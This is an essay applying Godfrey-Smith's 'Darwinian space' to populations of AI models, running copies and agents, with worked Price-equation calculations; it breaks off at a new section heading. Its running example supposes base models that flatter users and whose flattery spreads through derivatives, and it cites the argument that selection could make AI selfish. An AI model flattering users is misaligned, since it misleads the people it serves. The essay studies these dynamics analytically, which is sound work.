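# Paradigm and marginal Darwinian populations: where AI models, copies and agents fall

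## What makes a population more or less Darwinian

A Darwinian population is a collection of things that can evolve by natural selection, even if only weakly. Its members may be animals, plants, cells, viruses or genes, and perhaps things outside biology such as tunes or computer programs. The term comes from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who wanted to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a population evolves by natural selection with the graded question of how closely it resembles the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, grades this resemblance along several parameters. He treats them as the axes of an abstract "Darwinian space" for placing and comparing very different populations.

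Godfrey-Smith built the framework for hard cases in biology, such as lichens, aspen groves and genes that copy themselves around the genome. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would act on AI systems and make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, used the framework to reply that this conclusion does not follow. The members of an AI population could be sets of model weights, running copies or agents. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A running copy is one computation that uses those weights, and an agent is a running copy together with the instructions, memory and software tools that let it work on a task over many steps.

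### Lewontin's three conditions

The best-known definition of evolution by natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin and has three conditions. The members of a population vary in their traits. The variation is partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. Different variants leave different numbers of offspring. The definition does not mention genes or life, or require new variation to arise at random, which is why people have been able to apply it to ideas, firms and software.

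Lewontin presented the conditions as both necessary and sufficient. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon. A population has two large members and two small ones, which reproduce asexually. The large ones have three offspring between them, two large and one small, and the small ones have a single small offspring. The members vary, the large ones reproduce more, and offspring mostly take after their parents. Yet the new generation again has two large members and two small ones. If every offspring had matched its parent's size, three of the four would have been large, but the large parents' one small offspring offset this gain.

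The conditions can also fail where evolution occurs. Godfrey-Smith's earlier paper *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) describes a case in which individuals of types A and B all split into two, but A does so sooner because its metabolism is more efficient. Every individual leaves the same number of offspring, so Lewontin's third condition does not hold, yet A takes over. One can patch the definition for each such case, but a definition with enough qualifications to cover every case no longer predicts anything, while a simple one is strictly true only of idealized populations. O'Connor (2012), in a review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, regards the book's way out of this dilemma as its central contribution.

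Even when a population meets the conditions and does change, the conditions don't indicate how far the change can go. This is a bigger gap, and no rewording closes it. Populations of organisms have produced eyes and brains over some four billion years, while the cells inside a single worker ant meet the same conditions and will never produce anything of the kind.

### Minimal, paradigm and marginal populations

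The philosopher Kim Sterelny uses the example of a worker ant in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), an exchange in which three reviewers raise objections to Godfrey-Smith's book and he answers them. The ant's cells divide, and daughter cells resemble the cell they came from. Mutations make them differ, and some of the differences affect how well a cell reproduces. So the cells clearly form a Darwinian population, but a minimal one, which satisfies the basic conditions and has little else. A paradigm population has further features that allow selection to accumulate complex adaptations.

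Marginal populations satisfy the basic conditions only partly or approximately. For example, when a herd of buffalo grows and then splits in two, it is unclear whether the herd has reproduced or only individual buffalo have. Boudry and Friederich add human empires, which can grow at different rates without ever clearly having offspring, and computer viruses that copy themselves but never mutate. They also count the cells of an animal's body as marginal, whereas Sterelny would call them minimal, so writers use these terms differently.

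The borders are deliberately vague. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, another of the reviewers, compares the in-between cases to therapsids, the animals that link reptiles to mammals, which were just as real as their ancestors and descendants. This approach lets us ask how close wolf packs come to reproducing, and whether they are getting closer, without having to decide whether a wolf pack reproduces.

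Godfrey-Smith's account of what paradigm populations can do that others cannot depends on a distinction between two kinds of explanation. A distribution explanation takes a set of variants as given and explains why some are common and others rare. An origin explanation explains why there are any individuals of a certain kind at all. Selection clearly has a role in distribution explanations, but its role in origin explanations is much less obvious. The botanist Hugo de Vries, who gave the word "mutation" its modern sense, denied that it had one. He wrote in 1906 that selection was "only a sieve", since a variant must exist before selection can act on it.

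*Evolution and Natural Selection* uses the human eye to answer de Vries. Let X be a genetic background that needs just one more mutation to make an eye. While X is rare, the last mutation has to occur in one of very few lineages. If carriers of X do well, for reasons unrelated to any future eye, they become more numerous and the mutation is more likely to occur in one of them. Suppose it occurs once in ten million births. If a thousand carriers of X are born each generation, the expected wait is ten thousand generations; if ten million are born, it is one. Mutation alone has almost no chance of assembling an eye, and selection alone cannot make anything new, but repeated rounds of both can produce one. The argument requires the trait to depend on many changes. If a single mutation could produce it in any background, earlier selection would not make it more likely.

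This depends on the absolute number of X carriers rather than their share of the population. When rabbits multiplied in colonial Australia, the fittest proliferated, but so did many of the less fit. While there was room, one type could increase without another decreasing. Once food or space runs short, one type can increase only if others decrease, so relative and absolute success go together.

Sterelny raises bullhorn acacias as a complication. These trees grow hollow structures that house ants, and the ants guard the trees against plant-eaters. The ant-and-tree combination looks like an adapted unit, but it hardly reproduces as one, because acacias and ants produce their own offspring separately and a young tree need not get its ants from its parent's colony. Godfrey-Smith replies that two populations evolved here, each forming part of the other's environment, and that their products fit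 together. He calls this a co-evolutionary origin explanation. He grants that the combination is adapted but denies that selection acted on combinations as such. That seems right to me as an account of where selection acted, but it limits what one can infer from a position in Darwinian space.

A combination can score very low as a Darwinian population and still be intricate and well adapted, because its parts evolved in populations of their own.

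### The five main parameters

Godfrey-Smith grades populations on five main parameters, a list he calls "obviously incomplete". Paradigm populations score towards the high end of all five, though the scores are hard to quantify.

Fidelity of heredity (H) is how reliably offspring resemble their parents. Evolution doesn't require exact copying. Height can evolve even if no two individuals ever have the same height, as long as offspring are closer in height to their parents than to strangers. Complex adaptations need higher fidelity, because a small improvement has to last until the next one can build on it. When H is very low, errors in transmission break adaptations down faster than selection can accumulate them. Biologists call this an error catastrophe, and the earliest replicating molecules must somehow have avoided it. Modern cells avoid it by proofreading and repairing their DNA. Boudry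 and Friederich put the raw error rate of DNA copying at about 1 in 100,000 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic sequence), which proofreading and repair cut at least a hundredfold. H can also be too high, because a population whose members copied themselves without any error would stop evolving once selection had sorted through the variants it started with.

Abundance of variation (V) covers both the heritable differences that a population contains now and its supply of new ones. If V is zero, there is nothing to select, however high the other scores are. The evolutionary biologist David Queller, the third reviewer in the exchange, treats the genes at each site in the DNA as a separate population. If every member of a species carries the same nucleotide at a site, that population has no variation and is a poor Darwinian population, though it may become a good one as soon as a mutation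 supplies an alternative. H and V partly conflict, since every copying error lowers fidelity and adds variation. Sex reduces this conflict by making new combinations of faithfully copied parts.

Continuity (C) is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, in which each point represents a possible set of traits, nearby points represent similar sets, and height represents reproductive success. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger's well-known model of eye evolution assumes a smooth landscape, where each small gain in visual resolution brings a small gain in fitness. On a rugged landscape, nearly identical individuals differ greatly in fitness, and a valley of less fit forms may separate a rudimentary eye from a more complex one. A population there climbs the nearest small peak and gets stuck. A large enough change could carry it across the valley, but large undirected changes almost always harm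 a working organism.

Intrinsic dependence (S) is the extent to which differences in reproductive success come from individuals' intrinsic features. In Godfrey-Smith's sense, an intrinsic feature does not depend on the existence or arrangement of other objects. Body chemistry is intrinsic, unlike standing under a particular tree. Burian (2010), in a review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, illustrates low S with twins, one of whom is killed by lightning before reproducing while the other has many offspring. When most differences in success arise this way, the population undergoes drift, or change by accident. Godfrey-Smith's framework treats drift as what happens in one region of the space, which a population can enter by degrees, whereas biologists often describe drift and selection as two opposed forces.

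Some extrinsic features pass from parent to offspring, so low S does not always mean pure luck. Brushtail possums, for example, tend to live near where they were born. If one valley is safer than the next, possums born there will have more young, the young will stay, and over time more of the species will live in that valley. Location has evolved, in a sense, but only the possums' distribution has changed, and no new kind of possum has appeared. Sterelny doubts that intrinsic features deserve special standing, since beavers evolved dams and lodges that lie outside their bodies.

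The fifth parameter, reproductive competition (α), is how far one individual's extra offspring reduce the number that others can have. Possums again provide the example. Those on Black Mountain in Canberra rarely meet those on nearby Mount Ainslie, because part of the city lies between them. A possum that breeds well on one hill takes almost nothing away from possums on the other, so it is doubtful whether the two groups make up one population at all. Where α is low there is no struggle for places. A better variant can flourish without displacing anything, as the fitter rabbits did in Australia at first, and the worse variants carry on beside it. Where α is high, an advantage that arises anywhere has consequences for everyone. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations*, by contrast with accounts that start from heredity,

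 makes this kind of competition a core attribute of any population capable of paradigmatic natural selection, and *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) adds a further requirement based on whether members are exchangeable for one another.

### Reproduction as a matter of degree

To measure any of the five parameters, we have to be able to tell parents from offspring, and often we can't. A forest of quaking aspens, for example, may be hundreds of trunks growing from a single root system. Each trunk could count as an offspring or as part of one enormous plant. Many botanists have preferred the second answer because they held that a new individual must differ genetically from its parent. The biologist Daniel Janzen extended this idea to dandelions that grow from asexual seeds, and described all the plants descended from one fertilization as, in effect, a very large tree without a trunk.

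Godfrey-Smith rejects the botanists' genetic test because it would count a bacterium that divides without mutating as growing rather than reproducing, since its daughters are genetically the same as it was. But bacteria in a dish divide, compete and evolve, so the kind of reproduction that matters for evolution cannot require genetic novelty. He prefers to treat reproduction as a matter of degree and to say in what respects a given case falls short.

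He uses three more parameters for this. They apply to collective reproducers, things whose parts can themselves reproduce, such as an animal made of cells or a colony of termites.

- Bottleneck (B) is how far a new collective starts from a narrow stage, at the extreme a single cell. A narrow start gives the new individual a clear beginning and makes its parts genetically uniform at the outset.
- Germ/soma specialization (G) is how far some parts do the reproducing for the whole while the others do not. Eggs and sperm are specialized in this way in animals, and queens are in insect colonies.
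- Integration (I) is how far the collective hangs together in other respects: division of labour, dependence of the parts on one another, and a maintained boundary between inside and outside.

Humans score high on all three scores. A buffalo herd scores low on all three because it splits in bulk, most of its adults can breed, and each animal can live without the herd. An aspen that spreads from its roots lacks the narrow start that an oak has when it grows from an acorn. A case can be high on one score and low on another, so two cases of doubtful reproduction may be doubtful for different reasons.

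Animals reproduce as collectives. A single bacterium is the model case of simple reproduction because it divides using its own machinery. Viruses are scaffolded reproducers, which means they reproduce using machinery outside themselves. A virus particle depends on the equipment of the cell it infects to make another virus particle. Chromosomes are also scaffolded reproducers, since they rely on the cell around them to copy them.

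Scaffolded reproducers, which need outside machinery to reproduce, are not necessarily less Darwinian than the rest. While the machinery is there, a population's place in Darwinian space depends on its other scores. HIV, for example, depends wholly on its host's cells and is a paradigm evolver. Scaffolding does make a population fragile, because it cannot reproduce once the machinery is gone. Queller read Godfrey-Smith as saying that scaffolded reproducers are less Darwinian, and objected that a cowbird, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves the hosts to raise the young, evolves as well as any other bird. Godfrey-Smith answers in Dennett and colleagues that he never held that view.

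### How the cells of a body became less Darwinian

Populations can move through the space over time. Godfrey-Smith calls movement away from the paradigm region de-Darwinization. The standard case is the cells of an animal's body, whose distant ancestors were single-celled organisms that lived and competed on their own. Among those ancestors, a cell that divided faster or survived longer than its neighbours left more descendants, which could keep multiplying indefinitely.

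Body cells still meet Lewontin's conditions. They divide, and the daughters closely resemble the mother cell. They also vary, although people often describe the cells of one body as genetically identical. Godfrey-Smith estimates that each division adds about 1.8 new point mutations, since a human cell has about 6 billion nucleotides in its two sets of chromosomes and division miscopies roughly 3 in every 10 billion. Two cells whose common ancestor lies 40 divisions back have 80 divisions between them, so they should differ at around 144 places. The great majority of these differences are in DNA that does not code for proteins, but a few affect how a cell lives and divides.

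So heredity and variation are both present, but S has collapsed. Early in an animal's development, a small group of cells called the germ line separates from the rest, and all of the animal's eggs or sperm will come from it. Whether a cell belongs to the germ line depends largely on where in the embryo its ancestors were. If a skin cell has a mutation that makes it divide unusually well, its descendants may spread through a patch of skin, but none of them will give rise to a new animal, because they are in the wrong place. The effects of selection among skin cells end when the body dies. The next body begins from one fertilized egg, with almost none of the variety that built up among the cells of the last one. High G and high B in the animal thus produce low S among its cells and reduce their variation at the start of each generation.

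Competition has also weakened, since body cells do not compete with one another for places as their free-living ancestors did, except when they become cancerous. In a tumour, a cell's own mutated features again determine how much it multiplies, and it multiplies at its neighbours' expense. This is a partial return towards the paradigm region, though it usually lasts no longer than the body. The immune system depends on a milder process of the same sort. As *Evolution and Natural Selection* describes it, the body produces many different antibodies more or less at random, and a cell whose antibodies happen to bind to an invader proliferates.

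Plants have moved less far in this direction. An oak does not separate its germ line from its other cells early in life. Each branch grows from its own tip and bears its own flowers, so a mutation in the tip can reach the pollen and ovules on that branch. Branches that split hundreds of years ago are therefore separate evolutionary lineages on the same tree.

The way new individuals are produced can determine which cells have an evolutionary future, even if the cells themselves don't change. The grape variety Pinot Meunier is an example. The growing tips of a vine have three layers of cells, and pollen and ovules come only from the second. Pinot Meunier differs from Pinot Noir by a mutation in the first layer, which makes the plant smaller and its grapes ripen earlier. If growers had raised the vines from seed, the mutation would have disappeared with the plant in which it arose. They used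 cuttings, which carry all three layers, so the mutation has lasted for centuries.

Dennett points out that the same concept highlights what animal bodies have in common with insect colonies and complex cells. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that carry out respiration, descend from free-living bacteria and have lost most of their genes to the cell's nucleus. Populations can also become more Darwinian. In Sterelny's example, a population of wolf packs might be marginal at one time, minimal at another and paradigmatic at a third. As the larger units become more Darwinian, the smaller units inside them tend to become less so.

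### Axes that others have added

Since Godfrey-Smith left his list open, others have proposed further axes. Two come from Dennett, who thought the book gave them too little room.

One dimension runs from material to formal replication. In material replication the parent supplies some of the matter of its offspring, as when a DNA double helix separates and each strand becomes half of a new molecule. In formal replication the parent determines the offspring's structure but contributes no matter. Retroviruses such as HIV replicate formally. The virus causes the infected cell to copy the viral sequence into the cell's DNA, and the cell later builds new virus particles from its own materials. Prions are a more doubtful case. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same kind misfold, so it passes on a shape to molecules that already existed. Godfrey-Smith accepts that formal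 reproduction can support Darwinian evolution, but he and Dennett disagree about whether this makes heredity a matter of transmitting information.

Dennett's other axis runs from replication to persistence. Things can succeed by leaving offspring, or by lasting and growing while others disappear. A tribe that expands without founding daughter tribes is an example of the second, and so perhaps were the chemical networks that existed before anything on Earth could copy itself. Things that persist can also change over time. Godfrey-Smith regards persistence as a weaker basis for evolution than reproduction, but Dennett replies that Godfrey-Smith gives no grounds for thinking so.

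Boudry and Friederich add two more axes to cover AI. One is horizontal transmission, in which traits pass between individuals or lineages by any route other than from parent to offspring. Bacteria often acquire genes from unrelated bacteria, and companies borrow ideas from competitors. When inheritance is strictly vertical, from parent to offspring, the lines of descent form a tree whose branches stay separate. The more horizontal transmission there is, the more the branches tangle.

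Directedness is how far agents who foresee the results guide the process. Agents can direct variation, selection or both. A dog breeder who picks the gentlest puppy in each litter directs selection but not the variation among the puppies. An aircraft engineer who understands aerodynamics also directs variation, by proposing only designs that might fly. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* does not distinguish natural from artificial selection or require variation to be random, although it allows that selection may explain less of the outcome when variation is already directed. Boudry and Friederich go further, holding that an evolutionary process becomes less paradigmatically Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents.

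## Measuring the parameters in populations of AI systems

Placing an AI population on these axes requires measuring it, but the framework sets no units for any of them. Godfrey-Smith asks readers to imagine a score between zero and one on each axis, as Queller notes in Dennett and colleagues, but gives no procedure for assigning that score. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, quotes him as allowing, when pressed, that we may only be able to score populations as high, intermediate or low, or just as high or low, since the space is "a heuristic device". Queller would like to have measurements, but he finds the axes useful for thinking about selection without them.

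AI populations are easier to count than most wild ones because developers keep files, logs and version histories. It is therefore worth roughly estimating each parameter, using statistics familiar to biologists.

### A rough estimate for each parameter

For fidelity of heredity (H), pick a trait that one can put a number on, such as how often a model agrees with a user's false statement. Plot each offspring's value against its parent's and fit a straight line. The slope of the line is the estimate:

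H ≈ Cov(z, z′) / Var(z)

Here z is a parent's value and z′ is the average value of its offspring. Var, the variance, measures how spread out the values are, and Cov, the covariance, measures how much two quantities vary together. If the slope is 1, a parent that scores ten points above another has offspring that average ten points above the other's. A parent's score doesn't help predict its offspring's scores if the slope is 0.

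A high slope, like evolution, does not require exact copying. If retraining made every model five points worse at arithmetic than its parent, no offspring would match its parent, but the slope would still be 1. But the slope does not measure the scatter around the line, which can easily hide a small improvement, so researchers should record both. The slope can also be misleadingly high. The biologist John Endler's definition of natural selection, which *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* quotes, requires a resemblance at least partly independent of a common environment. A company that trains two successive models on the same data will get similar models even if it copies nothing from one to the other.

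Measuring abundance of variation (V) requires two numbers, the heritable variance and the number of new variants per hundred births. The heritable variance is the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope. For example, a yes-or-no trait that half the population carries has a variance of 0.25, so with a slope of 0.5 its heritable variance is 0.125. The second number is needed because a population can have high variance but produce no new variants, as with a thousand different models that nobody modifies any more.

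To measure continuity (C), researchers can match each individual with the ones most like it and correlate their numbers of offspring. If similar individuals have similar numbers of offspring, the fitness landscape is smooth, at least around the population's current position. The result depends on how similarity is defined, because two models can have almost the same weights and behave differently, or have unrelated weights and behave alike. Similar individuals that share a parent often also share a developer and an audience, which makes their success similar regardless of how smooth the landscape is.

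Intrinsic dependence (S) is the share of the variance in offspring number that intrinsic traits explain:

S ≈ Var(ŵ) / Var(w)

where w is the number of offspring an individual has and ŵ is the number one would predict from its intrinsic traits alone. This is a fair estimate only if the intrinsic traits cause the differences, which a correlation cannot establish.

Reproductive competition (α) is the total number of offspring that others lose when one individual gains one. Suppose a model gains ten derivatives, which are new models that people make by modifying it. If its rivals lose ten between them, α is 1, and if they lose none, α is 0. It could be negative if a popular model attracted developers who then modified its rivals too. Offspring counts alone are not enough to estimate α, because it depends on how many derivatives the rivals would have had if the model had not gained its ten. Estimating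 it would require an outside shock, such as the sudden withdrawal of a popular model.

Counts of offspring can also miss differences in speed. For the two types that both split in two, one sooner than the other, *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* works out a growth factor λ by solving this equation for each type:

1 = Σ λ^(−x) l(x) m(x)

Here l(x) is the chance of surviving to age x, m(x) is the number of offspring at that age, and Σ is the sum over all ages. A type that splits every day has a λ of 2, and one that splits every second day has a λ of √2, or about 1.41. If we start with one of each, after four days there will be sixteen of the fast type and four of the slow, even though every individual that split had exactly two offspring. Developers also work at different speeds, so for AI populations, counting offspring per month is safer than counting them per lifetime.

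### The Price equation and a worked example

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, connects heredity and reproductive success to the change in a population over one generation. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* is:

W ΔZ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the trait value of individual i, and wᵢ is its number of offspring. W is the average number of offspring, and ΔZ is the change in the average trait value from parents to offspring. Δzᵢ is the average trait value of i's offspring minus zᵢ, and E is the average over all parents. The covariance term, usually called selection, is positive when individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. The last term is transmission bias, the change that comes from offspring differing from their parents.

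In an imaginary population of four base models that developers can download and modify, Ash has 40 derivatives, Birch 30, Cedar 20 and Elm 10, so W is 25. Only Ash and Birch flatter their users. If we score flattery as 1 and its absence as 0, the trait has a frequency of 0.5 among the base models.

The average of wᵢzᵢ is (40 + 30 + 0 + 0)/4, or 17.5. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 25 × 0.5 = 12.5, leaves a covariance of 5. If every derivative matches its parent, the last term is zero, so ΔZ is 5/25 = 0.2 and the frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A direct count gives the same frequency, since 70 of the 100 derivatives come from Ash or Birch.

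If the slope is 0.5, three quarters of the derivatives of Ash and Birch flatter, as do one quarter of those of Cedar and Elm. The last term becomes (−10 − 7.5 + 5 + 2.5)/4 = −2.5, which cancels half the covariance, and the frequency reaches only 0.6. If the slope is 0, half of every model's derivatives flatter, the last term cancels the covariance completely, and the frequency stays at 0.5.

| Slope | Flatterers among derivatives of Ash and Birch | Flatterers among derivatives of Cedar and Elm | Selection term | Transmission term | New frequency |
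|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 5 | −2.5 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5 | −5 | 0.5 |

All three rows assume that if every base model had the same number of derivatives, as many derivatives would gain the trait as lose it. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, might well remove a habit more often than it adds one. Suppose half the derivatives of Ash and Birch flatter and none of Cedar's or Elm's do. The slope is again 0.5, but only 35 derivatives in 100 flatter, so the trait has declined even though its carriers had more than twice as many offspring. If five in seven of the carriers' derivatives had kept the trait, the losses would have exactly offset the advantage in offspring. The philosopher Samir Okasha holds that a population in which this happens still undergoes natural selection, although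 it does not evolve.

Lewontin's conditions can also hold without any response to selection, as they did for Brandon's large and small individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Okasha's explanation, and the same four models can illustrate it. If a quarter of Ash's derivatives flatter, along with all of Birch's, a quarter of Cedar's and half of Elm's, flattering models still have more offspring and the slope is still positive, at 0.25. But the flatterers number 10 + 30 + 5 + 5 = 50, so the frequency of flattery has not changed. This is because Ash has the most offspring, and most of them do not flatter. Okasha's condition for a response is that parents with more offspring must tend to have offspring with more of the trait. This could easily fail for AI models if the ones with the most derivatives are also the ones that developers change the most.

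The size of the covariance depends on how common a trait is as well as how strongly it affects success, so it cannot be used on its own to measure the strength of that effect. If nine in ten base models flattered, and flatterers still averaged 35 derivatives against 15 for the rest, the frequency of flattery would rise only from 0.9 to about 0.95.

### When promotion causes the differences

The offspring numbers of the four models have a variance of 125. Flatterers average 35 derivatives and the others 15, and this difference accounts for 100 of the 125. If flattery is what attracted developers, S is therefore at least 0.8.

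Suppose instead that developers would have found all four models equally useful, but the hosting platform listed Ash first, Birch second, Cedar third and Elm last because of commercial deals, and developers mostly took what they saw first. The models still have 40, 30, 20 and 10 derivatives. The covariance is still 5, and the frequency of flattery still becomes 0.7, 0.6 or 0.5, depending on heredity. But S falls to 0, because none of the difference in success came from the models themselves. A careless analyst would still report an S of 0.8, because the promoted models happened to be the ones that flatter. The platform could detect this error by randomizing the list order and checking whether the number of derivatives depends on the model or its position.

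If the platform instead promoted Ash and Birch because users enjoy flattery, S would stay high. The platform would then be part of an environment that responds to an intrinsic trait, as a predator responds to slow prey.

Okasha has a version of the Price equation that separates selection from drift:

W ΔZ = Cov(wᵢ*, zᵢ′) + Cov(μᵢ, zᵢ′)

Here wᵢ* is the expected number of offspring of individual i, μᵢ is how far the actual number differs from it, and zᵢ′ is the average trait value of those offspring. Someone who thinks a model's place on the list is luck will expect each model to have 25 derivatives. With perfect heredity, the selection term is then 0 and the drift term is 5. Someone who knew about the deals might expect 40, 30, 20 and 10, which makes the selection term 5 and the drift term 0. The equation holds either way, but neither version gives S, because Ash's position at the top of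 the list is not an intrinsic trait, even if it is known in advance.

Other equations leave less freedom than the Price equation to choose whether an effect counts as selection or luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a population in which one type has six offspring in warm years and four in cold years, and the other type has the reverse. In the Price equation, the weather's effect can count as luck. Many biologists instead assign each type a fitness and calculate the next generation's frequencies from it. They have to include the weather's effect in the fitnesses, and so count it as selection, because every year favours one type or the other.

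### Whether competition is essential

The four models' numbers are also compatible with any value of α, because the frequency of flattery among the derivatives is the same whether Ash took developers away from Elm or attracted people who would otherwise have modified nothing.

The philosopher John Matthewson gives competition a central place in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations*, but adds a condition, exchangeability, which he takes from the geneticist Alan Templeton. Roughly, individuals are exchangeable if one could take another's place. Competition alone would group too many things into one population. A chatbot and an image generator may need the same chips, so that each extra copy of one means one fewer of the other, but neither can do the other's job, so it would be odd to count them as one population.

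Queller treats α as a kind of replaceability and uses it to set boundaries between populations of genes. In his view, a gene that copies itself to a new site in the DNA has migrated, because it no longer competes with the alternatives at its old site. A language model adapted to forecast the weather would have migrated in the same sense.

Competition may not be essential to natural selection, since the Price equation has no term for it and the fitter rabbits in Australia spread before there was any shortage. Darwin treated the struggle for existence as central, but Lewontin's conditions do not include it. Weak competition (low α) may even help adaptation, because useful variants become numerous sooner. Competition seems to matter less for whether a trait spreads than for what happens to individuals without the trait.

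### What counts as intrinsic

S depends on the idea of an intrinsic trait, and Sterelny is not sure that this idea is well defined. A rat's food preferences, for example, depend on its mother and its early experience as well as its genes. Godfrey-Smith replies in Dennett and colleagues that a preference is intrinsic even if some of its causes are not. By the same reasoning, anything that training fixed in a model's weights is intrinsic to the model, even though it came from text that people wrote.

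Another of Sterelny's examples is harder for Godfrey-Smith to answer. In it, two birds perform a courtship display, and each has only a set of responses to the other's moves. The male cannot perform his side unless the female makes the right moves, so his ability to perform it is not intrinsic to him. Godfrey-Smith accepts this and treats the display as the product of two traits, one in each sex, that evolved together. Many AI agents are in the male's position. An agent may be able to book flights only while a certain website returns the expected pages, so this ability is not intrinsic to the agent, although its responses to the pages are.

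*Reconceptualising Evolution by Natural Selection* (Bourrat 2015) connects fitness to differences in properties that are both intrinsic and invariable, and treats differences in variable intrinsic properties as a form of drift. A running copy's weights normally stay fixed while it works, but the conversation it holds in memory keeps changing. If a copy did well because of what happened to be in its memory, Godfrey-Smith would count its success towards S, while Bourrat would count it as drift.

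Bourrat also argues that fitness depends on how finely one describes a population and over what period. Elm has the fewest derivatives, but if one of them had a hundred of its own, Elm would look like the most successful model after two generations. S can still be useful, but a score for it needs to come with a list of the traits treated as intrinsic and the period over which offspring were counted.

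### Whether one number per axis is enough

O'Connor's doubt about the space would remain even with better data. Populations have many traits, and she asks how to combine the heredities of those traits into a single H, whether by averaging them or by giving a minimum and a maximum. Her main example concerns continuity, C. In one population, the whole fitness landscape is moderately smooth. In another, half the landscape is flat, so changes in traits make no difference to success, and the other half is rugged. The two could have the same average C but would evolve quite differently. Scoring them as high or low does not help, because neither is obviously higher.

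Using the correlation between neighbours to estimate C makes this worse. Where the landscape is flat, any differences in success are due to luck or circumstances, so neighbours' success need not correlate, and the flat half may look as rugged as the rugged half. One would first have to check whether traits affect success there.

More axes could capture these differences, but O'Connor points out that the space is attractive because it is simple. She concludes that it is useful as an overview and that we should not expect one tool to serve every purpose. For AI populations, it would help to score each trait separately. The same fine-tuning may barely change a model's knowledge of history but completely change its tone, and an average H would describe neither accurately.

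### Selection without reproduction

All five estimates depend on counting offspring. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, Kulish and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show that natural selection can occur without offspring. In the simulation, the surroundings produce two types of unit, A and B, at random, and no unit is the parent of another. But units can change their surroundings so that more units of their own type appear there later, an effect biologists call niche construction. At regular intervals, an extinction removes every unit and leaves only the altered surroundings.

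B began with twice A's production rate, but when only A could alter its surroundings and resources were unlimited, A made up 83 per cent of the population after two extinctions. When B could also alter its surroundings, but half as effectively, B led at first and A overtook it later. With limited resources, A needed more than a dozen extinctions to become about as dominant.

Papale and colleagues then gave B an advantage in persistence by letting its units last 20 time steps, against 10 for A. B dominated when neither used niche construction, and A dominated when only A did. When both altered their surroundings and A was twice as effective, the two ended up at similar numbers. A dominated again once its effectiveness doubled. The last simulation had 100 linked sites, only one of which produced A at the start, and only A could alter its surroundings. At each extinction, a unit had a 1 per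 cent chance of moving to a neighbouring site instead of disappearing. A dominated the whole grid after 20 extinctions and had almost completely replaced B after 35.

This account replaces heredity with "memory", the stability of the mix of types in the population over time. It defines fitness as a unit's capacity to increase the share of similar units, by whatever means. The running copies of AI models might fit this description. One copy need not start another, but if copies of a certain model attract customers, the company that runs them will start more.

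Godfrey-Smith holds that things which do not reproduce are not units of selection. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, he considers a population in which nobody reproduces and a disease kills individuals of type B faster than those of type A. He thinks it is largely right to call this only part of evolution by natural selection, but admits it is hard to say how long one would have to wait, and for whose offspring, before the process was complete. Bourrat goes further and argues that reproduction and inheritance are distinct from natural selection and could themselves be products of it.

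The simulation supports Papale and colleagues on distribution explanations, since A became common because of what it did to its surroundings. But the simulation has only two types and no mutation, so it cannot explain the origin of anything new. Papale and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the accumulation of new variation to later models. Until someone builds such a model, there is little reason to place a population without reproduction near the paradigm region.

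### Choosing the individuals and the births

Burian observes that Godfrey-Smith treats populations as conceptually prior to the individuals in them. Measurement, however, has to start with the individuals and their parentage. The first test for reproduction in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* is whether there is a new individual that exists mainly because of one or more particular earlier individuals of broadly the same kind. This excludes growth, things that appear without definite parents, and the production of waste or tools.

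The philosopher James Griesemer would also require offspring to contain material from their parents and to develop before they can reproduce. Copying a weights file would then not count as reproduction, since no matter passes from one file to the other. Godfrey-Smith rejects both requirements because retroviruses evolve very well without passing on matter, and one can hardly say that they develop.

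Parents and offspring need not look alike at every step. A fern produces spores that grow into small, flat, heart-shaped plants, and these produce new ferns. Similarly, a developer may turn a base model into a chatbot and then use the chatbot's writing to train the next base model. If that sequence counts as reproduction, an estimate of H should compare base models with base models, as one would compare ferns with ferns.

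The parameters also depend on how large a unit one treats as an individual. Godfrey-Smith objected that one cannot count genes because there are too many ways to do it. Queller proposed treating each nucleotide as an individual, which makes counting easy. But with only four kinds of nucleotide, it hardly makes sense to ask about C. S also falls, because a nucleotide's success depends so much on the rest of the DNA. Larger genes avoid these problems but have no clear borders. AI populations present a similar trade-off. One can count a model's weights exactly, but the effect of each weight depends on all the others. A whole agent, with its instructions, memory and tools, has traits that could matter to its success, but it is unclear whether replacing one of its tools makes a new agent.

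The choice of what counts as a birth can change the result as much as the choice of individuals. Suppose 30 of Ash's 40 derivatives are only compressed versions of its weights, which run on smaller computers, as are 20 of Birch's, 5 of Cedar's and 5 of Elm's. If making a compressed version counts as a birth, then with perfect heredity flattery rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If only retraining counts, the four models have 10, 10, 15 and 5 offspring, and flattery stays at 0.5.

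## Running copies of a single model

Most people who use a chatbot share its model with many others. The company that runs the model keeps its weights in a file and loads that file onto many sets of machines, each of which can then answer users separately. Engineers call each running copy a replica. If replicas are the individuals in this population, loading a new one is the closest thing to a birth.

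### How a company serves a model

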